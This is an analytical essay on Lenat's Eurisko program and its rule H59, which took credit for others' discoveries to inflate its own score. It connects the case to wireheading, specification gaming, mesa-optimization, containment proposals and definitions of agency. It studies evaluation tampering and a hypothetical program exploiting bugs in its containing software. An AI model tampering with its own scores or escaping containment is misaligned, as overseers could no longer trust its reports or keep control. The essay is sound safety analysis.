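The aeroplane argument is good evidence that tinkering can produce a working machine, which Yudkowsky didn't deny. It is weaker evidence about safety, because early pilots who crashed could kill only a few people, and others learned from the wreck. Yudkowsky feared that the first failure with AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

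A bolder objection was that the warning itself was dangerous. One reader argued that humanity lives on a single planet with dwindling resources and needs better software to manage the complexity. If talented people avoided ambitious AI because of a threat out of science fiction, the reader said, they might throw away the best chance of survival. Another participant, asked what probability would justify concern, suggested one in 10,000 for either danger. At that level both deserve attention, and the choice between them depends on how likely each one is, which Eurisko gives no way to estimate.

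Others thought the danger was remote. One pointed to a respected 2005 paper in which a learning program controlled a simulated monkey in a five-by-five grid room, and doubted that such a program would break out and take over the world. Another replied that ape and human brains are very similar but have very different effects on the world, so small advances in design can matter a great deal. The monkey program fairly represented that branch of research in 2005, but it gave no reason to think the field would stay at that level.

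The exchange closest to the question of whether search is harmless concerned a program confined to mathematics. A reader proposed letting a program like Eurisko work only on theorems and on itself. It would return only a proof or a refutation, and its memory would be reset after each run. Under this proposal, the program would be a safe source of mathematical answers even if it became enormously capable.

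Another reader objected that people could adapt the method to less restricted subjects, that the program could alter itself wrongly, and that a very capable program might exploit a bug in the software containing it. The first reader answered that one could run the program on an abstract machine and prove the containing software correct, and that the worry about other people adapting the method applied to all AI research.

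Eurisko supports part of each position. It damaged the Lisp system it was running on while exploring ideas about programming, so limiting its subject matter did not contain its effects. A properly sealed machine would have prevented that damage. A proof checker would also have blocked H59's exploit, because a conjecture would pass or fail whatever names were attached to it. But wiping the memory after each run would have destroyed the heuristics that Eurisko collected over hundreds of hours. With these safeguards, Eurisko could still search but would lose much of the learning it was built for.

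Some readers doubted that anyone could rebuild Eurisko. One spent half an hour on Lenat's papers without finding out what the main loop looked like. The 1983 paper does describe the program's three nested loops, but in prose, and a programmer would have had to invent much of the rest.

Since early 2024 people have been able to run the recovered program without rebuilding it, and nobody seems to have reported any danger. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier statement that Eurisko itself was not far enough along to be a threat.

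### H59 as a wirehead

In the 1950s, researchers found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current through electrodes in their brains. Science-fiction writers called people who stimulated their own brains this way wireheads, and AI researchers borrowed the word for a system that takes control of its own reward signal and neglects the work the signal was meant to reward.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, brought Eurisko into this discussion in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that almost any capable AI, whatever its goal, would develop certain tendencies, including guarding itself against counterfeit utility. He described the Eurisko rule H59 as a parasite that put itself on the list of rules that had proposed highly rated rules, and so seemed partly responsible for everything good that happened in the program.

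But Omohundro expected advanced AI to resist this temptation. His example was a machine whose goal is to win as many games of chess as possible and which keeps count of its wins in memory. It could increase the count directly, but if it has an accurate model of chess and of itself, it can predict that doing so would lead it to win fewer games. Since its goal is to win games and the count only keeps track of them, it will protect the counter from tampering.

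Eurisko had no such model. In number theory, it had no separate idea of a good discovery against which to check its ratings, and nothing in it could conclude that H59's discoveries were false. So H59 shows that a scoring system without such understanding is easy to exploit, as Omohundro said, but it is not evidence for or against his prediction about systems with that understanding. Citing H59 as a preview of what a superintelligent machine would do requires a separate argument.

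The word "wirehead" also suggests a single creature that both feels the reward and controls the lever. H59 only put its name on findings. Separate code then raised its Worth, and Eurisko as a whole gained nothing. A rule that set its own Worth to 999 would have been closer to wireheading. The term "evaluation tampering" describes what H59 did without specifying what, if anything, was rewarded.

"Parasite" fits better, because H59 was one part of a larger system and took credit earned by other parts. It still overstates what Lenat reported. A parasite harms its host, and the only harm he recorded was a misleading score. A rule with a high Worth would probably have used running time, but he doesn't say that H59 did.

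LessWrong's wiki compares the heuristic H59 to a virus, but H59 put its name on findings and, as far as Lenat reports, did not copy itself. The closest thing to a virus in Eurisko's records is H1, which had dozens of near-copies.

### How the story changed

In a table of game-playing programs in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described Eurisko's play at Traveller as superhuman in collaboration with a human. This summary is careful because it makes Lenat's involvement clear without dividing the credit exactly. It is also rather generous, because the program's strength was in designing fleets before the battle, and Lenat did the playing.

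Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, included Eurisko twice in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, once for the fleets and once for H59. She began the list in 2018, and many other writers have drawn on it. It collects cases in which a system satisfied the letter of its objective in an unintended way. A broad category suits that purpose, but it groups a gamed rulebook with a tampered score, and the two need different remedies.

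The fleets surprised the tournament's organisers, whereas H59's score misled Lenat, who was running the program. H59 is therefore much more relevant to someone worried about AI that works against its operators.

Here are some of the changes that crept in as people repeated the story:

| Retelling | Claim | What Lenat or the printed records show |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's list | The winning ships were stationary and defenceless | Most of the 1981 ships were slow but heavily armoured, and most of the 1982 ships were fast and had no armour |
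| Krakovna's list | A game-playing agent collected points by claiming authorship | H59 was one rule among many, and its Worth was not a score in any game |
| LessWrong | Eurisko was much more powerful than any other player in the tournament | The runner-up had a similar though less extreme fleet |
| LessWrong | Lenat released no technical specifications in his lifetime | His 1983 paper describes the control loops and prints whole units, though not enough to rebuild the program |
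| A comment on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* | Heuristics "somehow optimized themselves" for claiming credit | Lenat described one such rule and did not report that it changed |

Most of these errors make Eurisko look more like a modern AI agent. "Game-playing agent" and "optimized themselves" suggest a system that learned to cheat by practising. Johnson's article had already given that impression in 1984. The errors about ships matter less for safety, but they show that writers were copying summaries without looking at the 1981 fleet list.

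### Sceptics before and after the code turned up

Another reader of *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* thought that "Clever Hans" was too kind, and suspected a "mechanical turk". The Mechanical Turk was an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. This comparison implies deliberate deception, because the Turk's owner knew that the machine couldn't play, whereas Clever Hans's owner had sincerely misled himself.

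The files that White_Flame found in 2023 are evidence against the idea that Eurisko was a Mechanical Turk, with Lenat secretly doing the program's work. They contain a real program, and the logs record it rewriting its own rules. But they don't rule out a Clever Hans effect, at least for the fleets Eurisko designed for the Traveller tournament. Lenat reviewed the program's results each morning, and he could have unknowingly steered it towards ideas he already half understood.

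The LessWrong wiki calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems. This is true only in a limited sense, because Eurisko improved its heuristics but not its control code, and it depended on people for its starting knowledge.

Other sceptics accept that the program worked but doubt that it still matters. One comment on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* predicted that later work had overtaken Eurisko's results, and that "only the mystery continues to capture attention". This is largely right for H59, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's Agent 114 is a similar case with much better records. Safety researchers no longer need to rely on one paragraph by Lenat to show that selection can favour tampering.

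The simplest objection to the safety reading is that H59 was a bug. Lenat's program let any rule write in the slot that recorded discoverers, and H59 did. Programmers have always had trouble with programs that don't check who is allowed to change a record, and they don't usually treat the fault as a warning about the nature of machines. Lenat himself described both H59 and the rule that condemned machine-made rules as strange "bugs", and he put the word in quotation marks.

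The quotation marks around "bug" are fair, because H59 earned nearly the highest score Eurisko could give, and an ordinary bug doesn't do that. One could still call H59 a bookkeeping fault. The safety writers also make a stronger claim, that better search would make such faults more frequent and harder to spot, but a single rule from 1981 is not enough evidence for that.

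## Whether the episodes amount to agency

People who call H59 a bug and people who call it a cheat agree about what it did, but disagree about what it would have done if Lenat had changed the program around it. A cheat would have looked for another way to get credit, whereas a bug would have kept doing the same thing. Several definitions of an agent depend on whether a system would adapt in this way.

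### What talk of aims predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat something as an agent when doing so helps us understand it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three levels at which he thought we could describe a system. The physical stance describes its physical properties, the design stance describes how it works and what it is for, and the intentional stance describes its beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing a chess program can't follow its calculations, but by taking the intentional stance can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing, because it is trying to win.

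The intentional stance adds nothing in the case of H59. "It wants credit" and a plain description of the rule both predict that H59 will put its name on highly rated conjectures. But "it wants credit" also implies, probably falsely, that if Lenat had moved the list of discoverers to a new slot, H59 would have looked for that slot. As he describes the rule, it would have kept writing in the old one.

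Describing Eurisko as having aims works better for the fleet search. Lenat could read every rule in the program but did not foresee its designs. Someone who knew only that it was trying to win simulated battles could have predicted that it would reject energy guns once thick armour made ships immune to them, as it did.

In number theory, Eurisko's aim is better described as keeping whatever raises recorded Worth than as finding good mathematics, the more obvious description. Only the first description would lead anyone to expect a score of 999 for a rule that found nothing.

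However, one can attribute a goal to almost anything. One could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues conclude that a further principle is needed to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. Predictive power is a reasonable choice, and by that standard H59 had no meaningful goal.

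### If claiming credit stopped paying

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way one time in four. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. If the cheese is later moved so that it is usually on the left, even a clever mouse needs time to learn this before it will head left, so the change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn of it.

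Thermostats are a harder case. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a trained program that no longer learns, and conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

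H59 by itself fails the test because it was a fixed rule that didn't check whether adding its name to a conjecture still raised its Worth. If Lenat had changed Eurisko to remove that reward, H59 would have kept adding its name.

The process that scored and preferred rules would have responded to the change. If Lenat had made it before H59 appeared, the rule would have stayed near its starting score, and nothing would have led Eurisko to prefer it. If he had made it afterwards, H59 would have kept its score of 999 until something lowered it, and his papers don't record how quickly a useless rule lost Worth. The response might have been slow, but the adaptive behaviour that makes H59 look greedy comes from the scoring and selection.

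Kenton and colleagues also show how to identify an agent's goal. The mouse adjusts to the ice only because its own position affects whether it gets the cheese, and it would ignore the ice if position stopped mattering. A similar test could show whether Eurisko's goal was good conjectures or high ratings. If a fault gave worthless conjectures high ratings, rules credited with them would still rise. If good conjectures stopped getting high ratings, rules that found them would stop rising. The selection process therefore pursued recorded Worth, and the quality of the mathematics mattered only as far as the ratings reflected it.

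### Four candidates

| Candidate | Change in what its actions do | Likely response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H59 | Signing no longer raises Worth | Goes on signing | Fails |
| The 1981 fleet | Armour no longer stops small weapons | The ships stay as they are | Fails |
| The whole program, left running | A weapon stops working in the simulator | Designs fleets without it | Passes, inside the simulator |
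| Lenat with the program | The organisers change the rules | Enters a different fleet | Passes |

The fleet is like the thermostat: a finished design that cannot respond to anything. During battles, Lenat made the decisions.

Eurisko as a whole is the strongest candidate for having something like an aim of its own. When something blocked its usual approach, it could find another. For example, it designed a ship to hit the lifeboat that ordinary weapons kept missing. Lenat does not say that he prompted this.

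But the aim was to win battles that took place inside the program. If the tournament's organisers had changed their rules and nobody had edited Eurisko's 146 wargame units, it would have kept designing fleets for the old rules. Lenat and Eurisko together pass the test because Lenat is human.

### Where to draw the boundary

These results depend on what one counts as the system. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgment about agency depends on such choices, because an observer must first decide where the system ends, which causes to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. Kenton and colleagues accept part of this, since their test can find an agent with one set of variables and miss it with another.

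People who claim that search is benign say that a search does not act on its surroundings. Whether this holds for Eurisko depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. It is mostly true of the whole program, which spent its time changing its own memory. But if the system is H59 alone, the lists of discoverers are part of its surroundings, and H59 acted on them whenever it ran.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that researchers cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits a system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour confuses real agency with imitation, and recommends examining the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

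Whether H59 counts as an agent may depend on the observer, but whether it would have kept listing itself as a discoverer of valuable findings after this stopped raising its worth score does not. Eurisko is an unusually easy case for both questions because a person can read its rules.

### Definitions that ask for more

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

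Sometimes a search produces something that itself searches. Hubinger and colleagues call this a mesa-optimizer, and they worry that its objective may differ from the one used to select it. Suppose a program learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to head for doors or to head for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that had learned to head for red things would skilfully go to the furniture.

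Eurisko roughly fits the definition of an optimizer, though the standards behind its Worth scores were spread across many rules that the search could edit. H59 does not fit the definition, because it looked for high numbers in new conjectures and did not compare alternatives. The heuristic that set off the search for a lifeboat-killer comes closer, but it relied on Eurisko's own machinery and, as far as Lenat's account shows, had no objective beyond winning.

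H59 was therefore an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call an outer alignment problem, a gap between what the programmer wanted and what the scoring rewarded. It would be an inner alignment problem only if H59 had an objective of its own. H59 did no search, but that alone does not show it lacked an objective, because Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them. The causal test also suggests that H59 had no objective of its own.

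By other recent definitions, Eurisko as a whole only partly qualifies as an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) calls for lasting effects on an environment, memory that carries over between interactions, and goals pursued by planning and carrying out several steps. Eurisko kept records for months and did a little planning, as when it collected uses of squaring in order to find perfect squares. But it affected the world beyond the computer it ran on only through Lenat.

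*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the causal test and adds that an agent must be able to represent how actions lead to outcomes. Eurisko could do this for fleets because the simulator predicted who would win, so it could work towards winning a battle. As far as the records show, it had nothing similar for its own scores, so it could not work out that a certain edit would raise a rule's Worth. H59 therefore arose in the part of the program least able to plan for it.

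H59 belongs at the lowest level of purpose on the scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the level for systems that merely react and have no representation of a goal. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) would probably exclude Eurisko too, since it reserves the word for systems that work in incompletely specified environments that include people, and a wargame with a hundred pages of rules is close to the opposite.

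*A Matter of Time* (2026) takes the strictest view, that a system is goal-directed in the full sense only if it maintains the conditions for its own existence, so a target assigned by a designer is not enough. H59 fails this test even though the Worth it gained protected it from deletion, because it would have done nothing to recover that protection if it had lost it. *A Matter of Time* does not count even self-repair as full agency unless the system can also anticipate.

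### Genes that spread at their carrier's expense

Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a search that selects organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to achieve anything and just carry out heuristics that evolution has selected. They offer this only as an analogy, but it fits H59 well.

Some genes are an even closer match. A male mouse normally passes each of his two copies of a gene to about half his young. A male with one copy of the t haplotype, a block of mouse genes, can pass it to 90 per cent of his young, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Males with two copies are sterile. The block spreads at its carriers' expense by interfering with the process that determines which genes get passed on, yet nobody supposes that it wants anything.

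The causal test has the same result as before. If impairing rival sperm stopped helping the block, the block would still impair them, but natural selection would stop favouring it. The comparison with H59 is imperfect because H59 did not copy itself.

Unlike planning, selection responds to consequences only after they have happened, and the causal test does not capture this difference. A chance edit had to produce H59 before its score could rise. A planner that understood the crediting code could have written such a rule deliberately and hidden it. The planner is therefore much harder to guard against, which is obscured by calling both of them agents.

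### Drexler's case for bounded search

Drexler, who analysed H59 with Miller in 1988, later argued in detail that very capable AI need not behave like an agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task.

One argument starts from Nick Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. If so, great intelligence can serve a small goal. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent would not change that.

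Bostrom also argued that a wide range of goals would give a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this applies to long-term goals, and that gathering resources is wasteful for a task that ends soon. He argues that if developers penalize computing use and side effects, stronger optimization should remove such behaviour, much as optimizing a car for racing removes passenger space.

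Drexler also separates the systems that propose answers from those that criticise them. He uses several different systems for each role, and any one critic can expose a bad proposal. Each copy is fixed and keeps no memory between problems, so the copies have little chance to work out a way to collude. In his engineering design example, some parts generate designs and others simulate and score them. None of them has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

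He accepts that a collection of such services may still drift towards gathering resources. He calls this a tropism, like a plant's growth towards light, and says it no more amounts to a will than an economy's tendencies do. The word also describes Eurisko's tendency to favour H59.

Eurisko violated nearly all of Drexler's conditions. It had no set end point, it kept its memory, its heuristics both proposed and rated conjectures, and it worked on improving its own parts. H59 therefore does not refute his argument. The fleet search was closer to his design. It had a definite task, a simulator to evaluate candidates, and a person who checked the results each morning, and it produced what Lenat wanted.

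Drexler also concedes points that fit H59. He writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and that evolutionary pressure has produced powerful agents from simpler beginnings, including our own ancestors. He wants more study of how groups of services might develop unintended, risky, agent-like behaviour. After large language models arrived, he judged in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence* that his general model still fitted quite well, though the technology had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

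### Harm without an agent

The main reply, made in the post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, is that the danger comes from searching very hard for the best answer, and agents are only one form it takes. The post begins with someone who has built a powerful text-predicting program, deliberately left gaps in its abilities, and believes these gaps make it safe.

Suppose a program searches for the cheapest bridge that passes a strength test, and the test doesn't include wind. Steel needed only to resist wind adds cost without helping the bridge pass, so the search removes it. A weak search might leave some of that steel in place by accident, but a strong one will remove nearly all of it, even though the program has no goal of making the bridge fall down.

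A defender of the benign search claim can say that a design harms nobody until people build it, and that engineers should inspect it first. That is a fair answer as long as the engineers can judge the design, but people had trouble judging Eurisko's work. Experienced players jeered at both of its fleets, in a game they knew well, and both fleets won. Lenat himself could not at first tell what H59 was doing.

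One reader of the post objected to the reply, arguing that agency and optimizing power are not independent under any reasonable definition. *Agents are dangerous* takes a middle position, arguing that optimization can be dangerous but agents are more so, because they can search for ways to affect anything they have a model of and can increase their own optimizing power.

Eurisko supports the middle position better than either extreme. It damaged the Lisp system, which shows that a search can do harm without being an agent. But the program had no model of anything beyond its own subjects, and Lenat reports no damage outside the Lisp system.

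### The premises that fail

The benign search claim rests on several premises, and the episodes damage different ones.

| Premise | Evidence against it in Eurisko |
|---|---|
| Candidates do nothing while the program tests them | New Lisp code damaged the system, and one rule called for the deletion of others |
| Candidates cannot change their own test | H59 altered the records behind its score |
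| People can judge a result before they use it | Players misjudged the fleets, and H59 puzzled Lenat at first |
| The search has no aim beyond its output | None |

The fleets do the least damage, because the score they earned was accurate: they really did win.

The episodes don't refute the last premise. Eurisko selected for recorded Worth, but that was a number inside the program. Neither Lenat's papers nor the logs show Eurisko trying to prevent a shutdown or get hold of another machine.

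### Search or write access

H59 needed permission to write in the records that set its score, and a process that produced many variants and preferred those with high scores. Eurisko gave high-scoring heuristics more running time, whereas an ordinary accounts program with a fault that puts the wrong name on transactions would not give the fault more running time because of it.

More search also makes such a rule more likely to turn up. If one edit in a thousand produces a rule that assigns itself undeserved credit, the chance of at least one such rule is about 26 per cent after 300 edits and about 95 per cent after 3,000. This increase does not require cleverer edits or a program that aims to cheat.

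The fleet search seems to show what happens without write access. Lenat reports loopholes in the game but no tampering with the simulator. However, the search may have had some write access. Three of the heuristics that ran the battles, including one that projected the winner, were units like any others, so another heuristic could in principle have edited them unless Lenat had put them in his protected code. It may be partly luck that none did, as far as he reports.

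Judging by H59, write access was the more important cause, and Drexler's separation of proposers from judges would have dealt with it. One version of that separation would ignore names and measure each heuristic's contribution by running Eurisko with and without it. Removing H59 would leave the same conjectures, so its contribution would be zero. This method still requires a trustworthy rating of the conjectures.

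Testing 300 heuristics this way, with a 500-hour run for each, would also have taken 150,000 hours, or about 17 years on one machine, while reading a name from a slot took almost no time.
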